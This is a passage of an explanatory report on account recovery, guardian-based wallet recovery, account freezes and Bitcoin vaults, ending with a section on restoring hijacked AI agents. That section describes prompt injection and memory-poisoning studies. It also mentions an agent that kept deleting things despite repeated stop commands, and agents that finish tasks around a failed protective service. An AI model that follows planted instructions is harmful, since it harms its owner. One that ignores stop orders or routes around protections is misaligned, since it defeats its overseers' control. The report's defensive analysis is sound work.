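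Schechter and colleagues consider this close to the worst case, because the guardians had not been told about their role, and people who knew what a genuine request looked like might have resisted better. But an abusive former partner may know the owner just as well as these callers did, so mutual friends would be risky guardians for someone leaving that partner.

Facebook tried the idea on a much larger scale. From 2013, owners could name three to five friends who would each supply a code, according to WTOP's *Data Doctors* (2022). Labnol's *Recover Your Facebook Account with Trusted Friends* describes an earlier version that also imposed a wait of about 24 hours after the owner entered the codes.

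In 2022, Facebook began telling users that it was removing the feature but gave no reason, so outsiders can't tell whether impostors had abused it or too few owners had set it up. KOB's *Facebook password security* describes how the removal affected the reporter's mother, who had changed her phone number and could no longer access the Hotmail address on her account. She had to start a new account without her pictures, posts or friends list.

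Blessing and colleagues argue that providers should reconsider trusted contacts for encrypted accounts. Calling several friends would be too much trouble for everyday sign-in, but it may be worth it when the provider can't decrypt the owner's photos.

### Wallets that enforce their own wait

In an ordinary cryptocurrency wallet, whoever has the secret key controls the money. In a smart-contract wallet, a program on a blockchain controls the money and can follow more complicated rules. For example, it might accept a new key if three guardians approve it and nobody cancels within 48 hours. No company can shorten that wait or overrule the result, even when guardians refuse to help the owner.

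Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum blockchain, argued for such wallets in an influential 2021 essay, *Why we need wide adoption of social recovery wallets*. A single key is convenient, but losing it can mean losing everything. Requiring several keys for each payment is safer but makes everyday use tedious. With social recovery, the owner pays with one key, and the guardians are needed only to replace it. Buterin later added that guardians can make money recoverable after the owner's death and stressed choosing them well, according to CryptoSlate's *Ethereum founder urges self-custody*.

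#### Argent

An owner who loses the phone that controls an Argent wallet can ask guardians to approve a new one. Argent's *How to add a guardian* says guardians can be people, spare devices or hardware wallets (small devices that store keys). Each wallet also starts with an automated guardian that checks the owner's email and phone. A new guardian becomes active after 36 hours, a shorter delay than Google's 7 days.

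Becerra Sanchez and colleagues describe Argent's procedure as approval by a majority of guardians followed by a 48-hour delay. Argent requires half the guardians, rounded up, so three of five must approve but only two of four, which is not a majority. IPTF, an Ethereum Foundation group, and an older Argent page both give the delay as 36 hours. A separate Argent recovery method uses an encrypted copy of the key in iCloud or Google Drive and has a 48-hour wait.

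Canceling a recovery requires agreement from at least half of the group made up of the owner and the guardians. With five guardians, that means three of the six, such as the owner and two guardians. A thief who has the owner's key therefore can't block the owner's recovery alone, as a thief with a trusted device often can in other systems. Argent warns that a wallet with only one guardian lacks this protection, because the owner's key is then enough to cancel.

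The same rule makes it harder for an owner to stop dishonest guardians. Suppose three of the five approve a fraudulent recovery. The owner needs both of the others to cancel it, and if one is on a long flight, the recovery may go through.

#### Safe

A Safe wallet can have several owners, called signers, and a rule for how many must approve each payment. The signers can name a recoverer, who may propose replacing any or all of them. According to Safe, the proposal takes effect only after a delay, 28 days by default. The signers can choose other periods, such as 7, 14 or 56 days. Until someone carries out the change, the current signers can cancel it with the same number of approvals as a payment.

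In Safe's own example, a wallet has two signers who must both approve payments. If one loses their key, the recoverer can propose a replacement. But if the recoverer is dishonest and proposes a thief, the remaining signer can't cancel the change, because canceling also takes two signatures.

Safe also doesn't notify signers when someone sets up, proposes or carries out a recovery, so they have to open the app to find out. If an owner checks a savings wallet every 60 days and a fraudulent proposal arrives at a random time, the owner has a 47% chance of seeing it within 28 days. A 7-day wait with a phone alert might protect that owner better.

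| | Argent, with five guardians | Safe |
|---|---|---|
| Who can start a recovery | Three guardians | The recoverer, which may be one person or a group |
| Wait | 36 or 48 hours, depending on the source | 28 days by default |
| Who can cancel | The owner with two guardians, or three guardians | Enough current signers to approve a payment |
| Who warns the owner | Argent, according to its older page | Nobody |

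Safe suggests that two or three friends create a shared wallet that requires approval from at least two of them, and use that wallet as the recoverer. One dishonest friend then can't start a recovery.

Guardians may also try to keep an owner out. *Guardians could prevent account recovery*, by security auditors at Zellic, describes a recovery program for another wallet in which a new request replaced the pending one. Colluding guardians could have kept replacing the owner's request so that its wait never ended. The developers changed the program to reject new requests while one was pending. That prevents this attack, but a fraudulent request could delay an honest one that came after it.

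### How many guardians should have to agree

Suppose an owner has five guardians. Each has a 10% chance of being unreachable when the owner needs help and a 5% chance of being corruptible, meaning that an impostor could bribe, threaten or fool them. These rates are invented. The example also assumes that all the chances are independent and that corruptible guardians will still help the real owner.

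If recovery takes three approvals, the owner is locked out when at least three guardians are unreachable:

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.86%

An impostor can take over when at least three are corruptible:

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.12%

The table gives the same calculation for other thresholds. In the last column, the wallet also has a delay, and the owner notices and cancels 80% of fraudulent recoveries, the limit used in the earlier cost model.

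| Approvals needed | Owner locked out | Takeover without a delay | Takeover with a delay and veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.001% | 22.6% | 4.5% |
| Two | 0.05% | 2.3% | 0.45% |
| Three | 0.86% | 0.12% | 0.02% |
| Four | 8.1% | 0.003% | 0.0006% |

If lockout and takeover are equally bad, requiring three approvals is the best rule without a delay, with a total risk of about 1%. With the delay, requiring two approvals is better, with a total risk of about 0.5%, because owners can veto enough fraudulent recoveries to make up for the easier requirement. This is true only if owners stop more than about 62% of fraudulent recoveries. At the 22% response rate in Markert's experiment, requiring three approvals would still be better.

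These figures assume that the owner can cancel alone. Under Argent's rule, the owner would also need two honest guardians to cancel, which would raise the risk of takeover with three approvals from 0.02% to about 0.04%.

The veto also doesn't protect an owner who has lost the key, because cancelling a recovery requires that key. Guardians are among the first people to hear about the loss, so a dishonest group of them could wait for the owner to ask for help and then propose its own key.

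#### When guardians know one another

Guardians who know one another may all fail at once. If all five are relatives, a family quarrel could turn them against the owner, or a trip together could leave them all unreachable.

Suppose each guardian is still corruptible 5% of the time, but in 1% of cases all five turn against the owner at once. With three approvals and no delay, the risk of takeover rises from 0.12% to about 1.1%. Requiring four approvals lowers that risk only to about 1.0%, while raising the chance of lockout from 0.86% to 8.1%. If the owner can cancel a recovery alone 80% of the time, the three-approval risk falls from 1.1% to about 0.2%, because the owner can cancel even when all five guardians have turned.

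An owner could make it harder for guardians to conspire by choosing people who have never met, such as a sister, a colleague and an old school friend. Schechter and colleagues suggested telling guardians about one another, so that an owner who remembers one could learn the names of the rest, but this would also make conspiring easier.

### Hiding guardians among other contacts

*Towards Self-Recovery and Metadata Privacy in Social Vault Recovery with Apollo* (Mishra, Colombo and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheme meant to protect owners who forget their guardians, without revealing who the guardians are. Apollo splits the key to an encrypted data store into shares and gives them to the guardians' devices. It also gives all the owner's other contacts fake shares that look just like real ones, so no contact can tell whether they are a guardian.

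After losing every device, the owner gets a new phone and gradually gets back in touch with people. Each time, the phone collects another share and tries the possible combinations. Once it has enough real shares, it rebuilds the key. The owner doesn't have to remember who the guardians are, or even that the encrypted data exists.

The fake shares make this search slow. If a key needed 10 real shares and the phone had collected 30 shares, real and fake, it would have about 30 million combinations to try. Apollo avoids this by splitting the key in two stages, so the phone can solve small groups of shares first. With shares from 30 contacts, the prototype searched every combination in 0.12 seconds, compared with more than 25 hours for the simpler design.

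Mishra and colleagues also calculated that an attacker able to get shares from every second contact would recover the key less than 0.1% of the time. An attacker who doesn't know whom to target has to approach many people, and any of them might warn the owner. But the scheme works best if phone makers build it into their operating systems, so that having shares on a phone reveals nothing. The researchers measured computation and simulated attacks, but didn't test whether people would trust or understand such a system.

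Apollo restores the old key, whereas Argent's guardians install a new one. Becerra Sanchez and colleagues call these secret-restoring and control-restoring recovery, and count 38 designs of the first kind, 16 of the second and 16 that mix the two. A wallet can enforce a waiting period before it installs a new key, but someone who has collected enough pieces of an old key can rebuild it on their own computer, where no program can make them wait. Apple's recovery contacts also restore a key, but Apple holds one of the necessary pieces and can run checks before releasing it.

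### Combining several ways back in

An owner might combine guardians with a backup key or a passkey. Chatzigiannis, Wang and colleagues published a formal framework in 2025 for analyzing such combinations of recovery methods, according to Becerra Sanchez and colleagues. The framework models attackers who act in their own financial interest, which matters when a guardian might accept a bribe.

An example shows why the combination needs its own analysis. It uses the five guardians with three approvals and adds a backup key that has a 1% chance of being lost and a 1% chance of having leaked.

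| Rule | Owner locked out | Impostor can get in |
|---|---|---|
| Guardians only | 0.86% | 0.12% |
| Guardians or the backup key | 0.009% | 1.1% |
| Guardians and the backup key | 1.8% | 0.001% |

Accepting either method nearly eliminates lockouts but makes takeover almost ten times as likely, because an impostor can ignore the guardians and look for the key. If both routes had a delay, as they would need to, and the owner canceled 80% of fraudulent attempts, the chance of takeover would fall from 1.1% to about 0.2%.

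A standard called EIP-7702 lets an ordinary Ethereum account adopt a smart contract's rules, which could include guardians and a delay. But Becerra Sanchez and colleagues point out that the account's original key still works. A thief who has that key can therefore bypass both the guardians and the delay.

### What researchers have tested

Becerra Sanchez and colleagues published their review in August 2026. They searched four databases in October 2025, followed references until they found no new relevant papers, and scored 312 studies for quality. Of those that met their standard, 118 dated from 2016 or later. They kept the 77 that were relevant to finance and described a way of recovering keys or control in enough detail to compare. They used GPT-5 to help screen titles and abstracts, and checked its decisions by hand.

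Becerra Sanchez and colleagues found that measures to help owners regain access often create new opportunities for abuse. Each guardian, backup device or cloud copy that makes lockout less likely also gives an attacker something to steal or someone to deceive or threaten. Of the 77 designs, 22 mention collusion in their threat descriptions and only 8 mention coercion. These counts show which dangers designers discussed, not how often attacks happen. The researchers think the coercion figure understates the problem, because few papers analyze coercion formally.

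Evidence about users is much scarcer than evidence about software. The review counted 56 prototypes, 50 performance tests and 28 formal proofs, but only three designs had user studies:

- Eighteen people gave pieces of a secret to 90 friends and relatives, five each, and later collected at least three of their five. This worked, but arranging it could take days or weeks.
- Twenty experienced wallet users tried to recover a key after a month by remembering where they had taken certain pictures. All of them succeeded, 18 on the first attempt.
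- Twenty-seven people tried three wallet designs. They finished tasks 71% faster with one that combined several familiar credentials than with a conventional wallet whose key only the user holds.

The first study is the closest to social recovery, and its results suggest that a 48-hour wait may add little to the time an owner already spends reaching people. But its participants were students, and nobody was trying to steal the secrets. None of the three studies tested guardians who were grieving, under threat or in a dispute with the owner. The 10% and 5% rates in the guardian example are therefore still guesses, and an owner choosing between two and three approvals has no measured rates to use instead.

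## Freezing quickly and handing over slowly

If any one of five guardians could hand over an account, an impostor would have a 22.6% chance of finding one who would cooperate, according to the invented rates in the previous section. Letting any one of them freeze the account is much less risky because a freeze gives nobody new control. A dishonest guardian could interrupt the owner's payments but couldn't take the money.

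Revocation goes further than a freeze by ending sessions and canceling passwords or keys. This locks out a thief who is using a stolen phone, but it may also sign the owner out of the only device that still works.

| Step | What it does | What happens if it is a mistake | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze | Stops activity | The owner can't use the account for a while | Lift the freeze |
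| Revocation | Ends sessions and cancels credentials | An owner with no other credential is locked out | The owner signs in again or sets up new credentials |
| Handover | Gives the claimant control | An impostor has the account | The provider can take the account back, but not what the impostor has read or spent |

NIST asks for less proof to report a stolen credential than to recover an account. One working credential, such as a password, is enough to make the report. The provider may then suspend the suspect credential, and should restore it if the owner signs in another way and asks for it back. Before canceling a credential permanently, the provider has to weigh whether the request is genuine. But NIST notes that leaving a compromised credential active usually does more harm than canceling one by mistake.

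Google's *What to do if your account is compromised* describes a similar separation for hijacked advertising accounts. Google suspends the account, pauses the campaigns that the intruder created or changed, and removes the compromised users. It then emails a list of the changes to people who were administrators before the break-in, except the one whose login the intruder used. One of them has to sign in again with a second factor and change their password before deciding whether to undo the changes. Excluding the hijacked login matters because that decision is final.

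### Two thresholds

Weak evidence can justify stopping an account, but only strong evidence or an unopposed wait should transfer it. This follows from the costs of the possible mistakes. Let p be the chance that someone has hijacked the account, F the cost of a mistaken freeze, and D the damage that a correct freeze prevents. Freezing costs (1 − p)F on average, and leaving the account alone costs pD. Freezing is better when

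pD > (1 − p)F, which means p > F/(F + D)

For a handover, let s be the chance that the claimant is the owner, H the harm of giving the account to an impostor, and R the harm of refusing the owner. Handing over is better when

sR > (1 − s)H, which means s > H/(H + R)

With the invented costs F = $50, D = $2,000, H = $5,000 and R = $500, the provider should freeze the account if the chance of a hijacking is above about 2.4%. It should hand over the account only if the claimant has more than about a 91% chance of being the owner.

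The table applies these costs to a caller who says someone has hijacked their account. It assumes that the caller is either the owner of a hijacked account or an impostor trying to get into a safe one, so p and s are equal.

| Chance that the caller is the owner | Cost of leaving it running | Cost of freezing | Cost of refusing | Cost of handing over | Best decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $20 | $49.50 | $5 | $4,950 | Do neither |
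| 30% | $600 | $35 | $150 | $3,500 | Freeze only |
| 95% | $1,900 | $2.50 | $475 | $250 | Freeze, then hand over |

In the second case, a provider should therefore freeze the account while it asks for more proof, even if it thinks the caller is probably lying.

The threshold for freezing an account depends on how quickly the owner can lift a mistaken freeze. The earlier cost model assumed that one day's lockout costs $50. If lifting the freeze takes a week, F rises to $350 and the threshold to about 15%. If it takes 30 days, the threshold rises to about 43%, and the provider can no longer freeze an account on weak evidence.

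An unopposed wait can move a claim past the threshold for handover, but only if the claim was already fairly strong. In the earlier model, three days without an objection raised the chance that the claimant was the owner from 90%, just short of the 91% threshold, to about 96%. But that model assumes 20% of owners are unable to object, so a claimant whose chance starts below two in three can't reach the threshold however long the provider waits. A claim that starts at 50% levels off at about 83%. The provider would have to ask that claimant for more evidence or find a way to reach more owners.

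### When a hijacker is active during the wait

If a thief is using the owner's signed-in phone during a recovery wait, freezing the account stops the thief from spending money or resetting the owner's other passwords. The provider can then take a week to check the owner's passport without giving the thief another week of access to the owner's email.

The freeze can also stop the thief from objecting, but this is risky if freezing an account requires little proof. An impostor could freeze the account and then claim it while the real owner is unable to object. It is safer to let an objection during a freeze pause the handover, without ending the claim or lifting the freeze, while the provider asks both people for more evidence. The thief can still press "deny" on the stolen phone, but that no longer defeats an owner who has a passport or a printed code.

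The game store Steam handles disputed accounts in a similar way. If two people offer roughly equal proof of ownership, its support staff ask for stronger proof. If neither can provide it, this rule leaves the account frozen, which hurts the owner but keeps the thief from using it.

Argent lets a single guardian lock an Ethereum wallet for five days, however many guardians the owner has. The locked wallet can't make payments or add guardians, but recovery can continue. Argent delays recovery by 36 or 48 hours, so the owner has at least three days to get a new phone and collect approvals and still finish before the lock ends. A thief with only the owner's key can't lift the lock. However, the owner can remove guardians while the wallet is locked, and the thief may be able to as well.

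With the invented costs above, a 22.6% chance that at least one guardian is corruptible gives an expected loss of about $11 if each guardian can lock the wallet, but about $1,130 if each can hand it over. Any one guardian can also unlock the wallet, so a corrupt guardian could help a thief by lifting a lock that an honest guardian had set. Requiring two guardians to unlock it would make this harder, but it would also make a malicious lock harder to lift.

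Argent's wallet for another network, Starknet, let a guardian transfer ownership alone. But the transfer took seven days, and the original owner could override it at any time, according to Consensys Diligence's security audit, *Argent Account & Multisig for StarkNet* (2023).

### Lock functions at online services

Some services put a lock link in the emails they send about account activity. Steam includes a link to its *Self Locking Tool* in notices about password changes, email changes and requests for sign-in codes. Anyone who can open the notice can stop purchases, gifts and trades on the account. An intruder can't stop Steam from sending the link by changing the account's email address. To unlock the account, the owner must use the code Steam issued with the lock or prove ownership to support staff. Steam offers no other way to lock an account, so an owner who notices strange trades has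 to find one of these emails first.

The cryptocurrency exchange Deribit also makes locking easier than unlocking. According to Deribit's *Emergency locking an account*, every authentication email contains a lock link, which can also disable the keys that let programs use the account. Unlocking requires security checks that can take several business days. Coins.ph's *How to Activate Your Account's Security Lock* describes a lock that signs out every device and blocks new logins, withdrawals and password changes.

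To freeze an account at Unchained, which helps customers store bitcoin, the customer must sign in to its app and type the word LOCK. The sign-in keeps strangers from freezing the account, but an owner who has lost their phone may need to call the company instead. To lift the lock, the customer must have a video call with staff.

Even after an owner locks an account on the exchange Crypto.com, pending withdrawals still go through and existing trading bots keep working, according to the help page *One-Button Lock*. A thief who requests a withdrawal a minute before the lock may therefore still get the money. An owner who sets off the lock by mistake can also lose money, because they can't close open derivatives positions while the exchange can still sell their assets to cover losses.

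Google's Remote Lock for Android phones requires very little proof because a mistake is easy to undo. *Protect your personal data against theft* says that someone who has set up the feature can lock the screen from any browser by entering their phone number and completing a CAPTCHA. The owner can then unlock the phone the usual way. Erasing the phone, however, requires signing in to the account. If a mistaken lock causes the owner $1 worth of annoyance and a correct one still prevents $2,000 of damage, locking is worthwhile when the chance of theft is above 0.05%.

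### Vaults that can call back a withdrawal

A freeze comes too late if the thief has already moved the money in a payment that nobody can reverse. In *Bitcoin Covenants* (2016), Möser, Eyal and Sirer proposed a vault that delays withdrawals. The owner starts a withdrawal with an ordinary vault key, and it appears publicly on the blockchain, but the coins stay locked for a set time, such as 100 blocks, or about 17 hours at Bitcoin's usual rate. During that time, the owner can use a separate recovery key to redirect the coins immediately into a new withdrawal, which restarts the wait.

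A thief who has only the vault key gets nothing if the owner notices in time. Hacking Distributed's *How to implement secure bitcoin vaults* (2016) argues that vaults would also deter theft, because thieves are less likely to attack if they don't expect to get away with the money.

If the thief has both keys, the owner and the thief can keep canceling each other's withdrawals, so neither can spend the money. *Bitcoin covenants unchained* (2020) is therefore only half right to call key theft "ineffective" against such a vault. Möser and colleagues acknowledge that the thief could still blackmail the owner by offering to release the coins for a share. The thief would then have to contact the owner, which could help investigators.

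The owner pays a network fee for each cancellation, so a longer delay saves money by requiring fewer of them. An owner who responds just before each deadline would have to cancel about 526 times a year with a 100-block delay, but only about 12 times with a 30-day delay. However, the 30-day delay would also apply to every honest withdrawal from the vault.

#### Who may call a withdrawal back

A later proposal, *BIP 345* (O'Beirne and Sanders, 2023), limited what a stolen recall key could do. Recalled coins could go only to a destination that the owner had chosen when setting up the vault, so a thief could interrupt withdrawals but couldn't use the key to send the coins to themselves.

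The owner can therefore keep the recall key somewhere easy to find. O'Beirne and Sanders recommend writing it down offline and keeping copies. If it leaks, the thief can be a nuisance, but an owner who loses both it and the withdrawal key will probably lose the coins. The key to the recovery destination needs much stronger protection because it controls the money after a recall.

O'Beirne and Sanders also describe vaults that need no recall key. Anyone who knows the recovery details can send the coins to the chosen destination, which protects an owner who has lost every key except the one to that destination. But the first recall makes those details public, and *Bitcoin Vault Covenants*, an unsigned website, points out that a stranger could keep blocking the owner's withdrawals by recalling the coins.

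A recall works only if someone is watching for unauthorized withdrawals. O'Beirne and Sanders suggest using a watchtower, a service that monitors the blockchain and either alerts the owner or starts the recall itself. Lillian Wang, in *A Comparison of Bitcoin Covenant Proposals for Vaults*, adds that a watchtower works better if each withdrawal must specify its final destination at the start, because it can then recall any payment to an address the owner hasn't approved. Without this requirement, a theft looks like a legitimate withdrawal until the delay is over.

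Bitcoin would need new rules to support these vaults directly. O'Beirne and Sanders's proposal is now closed in favor of a more general one, BIP 443. Wang explains that owners can imitate a vault today by signing the withdrawal and recall transactions in advance and then destroying the key that signed them. An owner who loses the stored withdrawal transaction may lose the coins. Someone who steals the stored transactions can use them to force the owner into the recovery process, according to *Custody Protocols Using Bitcoin Vaults* (2020). The thief gets no money but can temporarily keep the owner from using it.

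### Using a freeze against the owner

The main objection to easy freezes is that they let anyone block an owner from using their account. A shopkeeper could freeze a rival's account just before a holiday sale, and an abusive partner could cut off a survivor's phone.

Extortionists have misused a lock function. MacRumors' *Hackers Using iCloud's Find My iPhone Feature to Remotely Lock Macs* (2017) describes attackers who used people's iCloud passwords to lock those people's Macs with a passcode. Two-factor authentication didn't help, because Apple let people use Find My iPhone without it in case they had lost their only trusted device. According to Laptop Mag's *Hackers Locking, Ransoming Macs*, an attacker demanded $50 in Bitcoin from one victim. Another victim worried about a long wait for help because the local Apple repair desks were full for a week.

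These attackers could freeze the Mac and also set the passcode that released it, which the owner didn't know. Someone who starts a freeze should never be able to choose how it is released. Android's Remote Lock prevents this by accepting only the phone's existing screen lock.

Even so, Android Authority's *Android Remote Lock stops letting anyone who knows your number lock your* (2025) reported that anyone who knew an Android phone's number could lock it if the feature was turned on. Google then added an optional security question, which helps ensure that only the real owner can lock the device, according to its *New Android Theft Protection Feature Updates* (2026).

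The security question may do more harm than good for owners whom nobody is harassing. If they forgot their answers as often as people in the 2009 study did, one in five would forget within six months and be unable to lock a stolen phone. The question would protect them only from pranks that take seconds to undo. The people most likely to misuse the lock may also know the answer. Tom's Guide's *Google is reportedly working on a fix for an annoying flaw* mentions shared households, for example, as a place where the feature could be a nuisance.

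#### Limiting the harm

A freeze that expires limits the damage from one false report. Argent's lock lasts five days, and the cryptocurrency exchange Luno also disables most features for a fixed number of days. But a thief can wait for the freeze to end, and a malicious reporter can ask for another one. The provider could extend a freeze only when the reporter brings new evidence. This would stop many malicious renewals, but it could leave an owner unprotected while they wait for a replacement passport.

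Google allows only two remote locks per phone in 24 hours, which still lets a harasser lock a phone twice every day. The limit may also help a thief, who could use up both locks in the morning and steal the phone that afternoon, when the owner has none left. Limiting each reporter instead of each phone would keep the owner's locks available, but an extortionist could get around that limit by reporting under many names.

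A partial freeze can block the most dangerous actions and leave the rest of the account working. When someone marks an iPhone as lost, Apple suspends its payment cards, but the phone can still receive calls. An email provider could let people read a frozen mailbox while blocking outgoing mail, deletions and password changes. A survivor could still see a message from a lawyer. But a hijacker could also read the mailbox, including any password reset codes from other services, so the provider would have to hide those codes or block reading too.

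The provider could also take a deposit from anyone who files a report and give it to the owner if the report proves false, much as Blackshear's scheme does with claim fees. If a rival would gain $200 from freezing a shop's account and has a 50% chance of losing the deposit, the deposit would have to exceed $400 to make the attack unprofitable. Someone whose wallet and phone have just been stolen may not have $400, while an abusive partner may be willing to pay it and an extortionist might use someone else's card.

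A flood of false reports can also make automatic freezing do more harm than good. With the invented figures above, one correct freeze prevents as much harm as 40 mistaken ones cause. If 100 owners report real hijackings each day, freezing every reported account stops being worthwhile above 4,000 false reports a day, which a bot could easily send. The provider would then have to ask for a credential, as NIST does, or for a guardian's approval.

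Requiring a password to freeze an account stops bots, but not an abusive partner who knows the password. A survivor might prefer a setting that allows a freeze only if a guardian they chose approves it. But if a thief took the survivor's phone at night, the survivor would have to wake the guardian before freezing the account.

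## Returning a hijacked AI agent to its owner

Stopping activity quickly matters even more when software acts for the owner. An AI agent is a program built on a language model that acts through tools and accounts on someone's behalf. Suppose a shop owner has one that reads her email, pays suppliers and updates her website. If an attacker hijacks the agent, it can act for the attacker all night. A hijacking can happen in three ways.

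An impostor may take over the account an owner uses to run an AI agent. The impostor can then give the agent orders through its normal controls, and the owner loses access to both the account and the agent.

An attacker may instead steal only the agent's keys, the secret codes it presents to her bank or mailbox. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, warns that this is easier when organizations protect the keys poorly, share them among agents or never change them. A thief with the keys can make payments in the agent's name without access to the agent itself, and the records will look like the agent's normal work.

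The third way is prompt injection, which means planting text in what an agent reads so that the agent follows someone other than its owner. In one of the agencies' examples, a phishing email gets a mail-monitoring agent to download malware. The attacker doesn't need to steal keys, because the agent uses its own valid ones.

| How the attacker controls the agent's work | Can the owner still sign in? | What account recovery does | What else she needs |
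|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen account | No | Gives her back the agent's controls | Undo the thief's changes |
| Stolen keys | Yes | Nothing, because she never lost the account | Cancel the keys and issue new ones |
| Prompt injection | Yes | Nothing, because she never lost the account | Remove the planted text and whatever the agent saved because of it |

Account recovery restores what the owner lost only when someone has stolen the account. Even then, she may have more to do, because attackers can combine methods. An account thief can copy the agent's keys before she gets back in, and an attacker might plant text that gets an agent to reveal its keys.

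### What the owner has to get back

An agent has more parts than an ordinary account, and an attacker can leave something behind in each of them.

| Part of the agent | What an attacker may leave behind | What the owner should do |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-in | A new passkey or recovery address | Remove unfamiliar credentials |
| Sessions and access tokens | A session that outlasts a password change | End every session and check that the old tokens fail |
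| Instructions | A changed standing order, such as a new payee | Compare them with a saved copy |
| Stored memory | A false preference or procedure | Inspect it or restore an earlier version |
| Installed tools | A malicious add-on | Remove it and cancel any keys it could reach |
| Scheduled and queued actions | A payment set for next week | Hold them all and approve them one at a time |
| Copies and sub-agents | Another agent with its own keys | Stop any that she doesn't recognize |

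An agent can create helpers, called sub-agents, for parts of a task, and the owner may not know how many exist. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend keeping a register of approved agents and keys, regularly comparing it with what is running, and refusing access to anything that isn't on it.

If the owner has only lost her key, getting it back is enough. If a thief has a copy, the owner needs a new key so that the copy stops working. Becerra Sanchez and colleagues call this control-restoring recovery.

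Most of the recovery designs in their review wouldn't do this. Of the 77 designs, 46 return the same secret or an equivalent one, and 17 set up a new credential or controlling relationship. The review calls what happens after recovery "a common blind spot", because many papers don't cover whether to replace keys, remove old helpers, quarantine a device or check what happened. These designs mostly protect cryptocurrency wallets, whose owners may only have lost a key, but the owner of a hijacked agent can't skip the steps after recovery.

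New keys don't solve prompt injection either. If the planted instruction is still in the agent's memory, the agent will use the new keys to carry it out. The owner therefore has to remove the instruction before giving the agent new keys.

### Planted instructions that stay in memory

Many agents save notes between sessions so that owners don't have to repeat their preferences. One malicious email can therefore affect an agent's work long after the agent has read it. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) showed that outside content could make ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini store false memories about a user, which could influence later conversations and tool use. Protective instructions in the prompt worked inconsistently across models.

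*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) measured how long such an instruction keeps working. It used 155 sequences of up to 60 ordinary tasks, covering office work, travel, banking and team chat. The simulated attacker acted in only one task per sequence, usually the first, by adding a malicious instruction to the result of a tool the agent had used. Each later task began with a fresh context, so the instruction could affect it only through the agent's memory.

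The researchers tested five memory systems, first with a basic instruction and then with one that another AI model had repeatedly rewritten to suit the system. The table shows results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna on the 93 sequences that stayed within one kind of work. The last column covers only later tasks in which the memory system supplied some form of the rewritten instruction. It gives the share of those tasks in which at least one supplied entry was a copy made after the original attack.

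| Memory system | Sequences with a later malicious action, basic instruction | The same, rewritten instruction | Contaminated tasks that involved a later copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 46% | 71% | 63% |
| Memora | 39% | 67% | 52% |
| Letta | 17% | 51% | 54% |
| Mem0 | 15% | 40% | 46% |
| Graphiti | 25% | 30% | 37% |

The agent often showed no sign of trouble at first. With the rewritten instructions, it carried out the attacker's goal during the original task in only 4% to 26% of sequences, depending on the memory system. An owner who checked only what the agent did just after it read a suspicious email could easily conclude that the attack had failed.

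When an agent acts on a planted instruction, it may save a record of what it did, and that record can later look like an established practice. Deleting the original entry would leave these records in place, which makes the agent's memory harder to clean. In the A-MEM tests, 63% of contaminated tasks involved at least one such record.

In longer sequences that mixed several kinds of work, planted instructions lost influence over time in four of the five systems. With Letta, the agent still acted on them in about 15% of tasks more than 30 tasks later. But when Yang and colleagues first filled the memory with about 50 ordinary conversations, Letta's rate fell to zero. Memora had the highest rate in that test, at about 5% of later tasks, although 45% of its sequences still included at least one malicious action.

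These figures don't show how often real attacks succeed, because the researchers planted an instruction in every sequence and didn't evaluate defenses for memory. Such defenses may be hard to build without making agents less useful. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that saving and retrieving memories aggressively helps agents with long tasks but also gives attackers more opportunities. Existing defenses against prompt injection covered these attacks only partly.

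### Rolling an agent back

The owner could return the agent to a checkpoint, a saved copy of its earlier state, instead of looking for every bad entry. The checkpoint has to include the agent's memory. *SafeHarness* (2026) describes a security system that saves the agent's memory along with its files, so that a corrupted memory doesn't survive the rollback.

Choosing the right checkpoint can be difficult. Suppose the shop owner's agent reads a malicious email on day 3, and she notices a strange payment on day 20. The checkpoint from day 19 contains the planted instruction. The one from day 2 is clean, but restoring it loses 18 days of legitimate notes. The email is also still in her mailbox, and the restored agent has no record that it was dangerous, so she has to remove it before the agent reads it again.

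*AgentRewind* (2026) restores an agent's context and working environment together, but keeps information from earlier attempts so that the agent can do better next time. This makes sense after an ordinary mistake, but after a hijacking that information might include the attacker's instruction, so the owner would need to check it too.

A rollback can also create new problems if it restores only some parts. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) gives the example of an agent that cleans a malicious software folder and scans the result. If a rollback brings back the old folder but keeps the later record of the scan, the agent may release malicious software as verified, even though the folder and the record are each accurate copies of something that once existed.

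Some traces may be outside the agent. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports an audit of models from seven open-weight families, in which the server kept temporary working data from an abandoned line of work. The leftover data changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, even though the discarded text was no longer in the request. This can happen only if the server session continues through the rollback, so restarting the agent in a new session should reduce the risk.

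Restoring an agent to an earlier checkpoint cannot undo a payment or an email it has already sent. In an example from *ACRFence* (2026), an agent sends $500 to Bob and then crashes. The operator restores it to a point before the transfer. The agent sends the money again with a new reference number, so the bank treats it as a different payment. The paper also lists problems with repeated or leftover actions across 12 agent frameworks, the software developers use to build and run agents.

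*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system that records a compensating action for each change the agent makes in an outside system, and carries out those actions during a rollback. For example, canceling a hotel reservation could compensate for making it. This works only if a suitable action exists and succeeds. A bank may refuse to reverse a payment, and a stranger who has read a confidential email will still know what it said.

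### From the alarm to the agent's return

Suppose the shop owner's bank texts her at 9:00 on Monday about a $900 payment to a company she doesn't recognize. She can still sign in to the agent's account, but she doesn't know whether someone has stolen the agent's keys or planted an instruction. Her first steps have to work in both cases.

She freezes the agent at once, since a freeze requires less proof than a handover. The control she uses has to work from outside the agent, because an agent can ignore a message asking it to stop. AI Investigations, a website with guides to investigating AI incidents, describes an agent that kept deleting things despite repeated commands to stop, until its operator ended the process on the machine itself.

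The freeze should cover all of the agent's tools together. *The Detour Is the Danger* (2026) found that when a protective service fails, agents may finish a task another way, without the protection. An agent that loses one payment tool might similarly switch to another.

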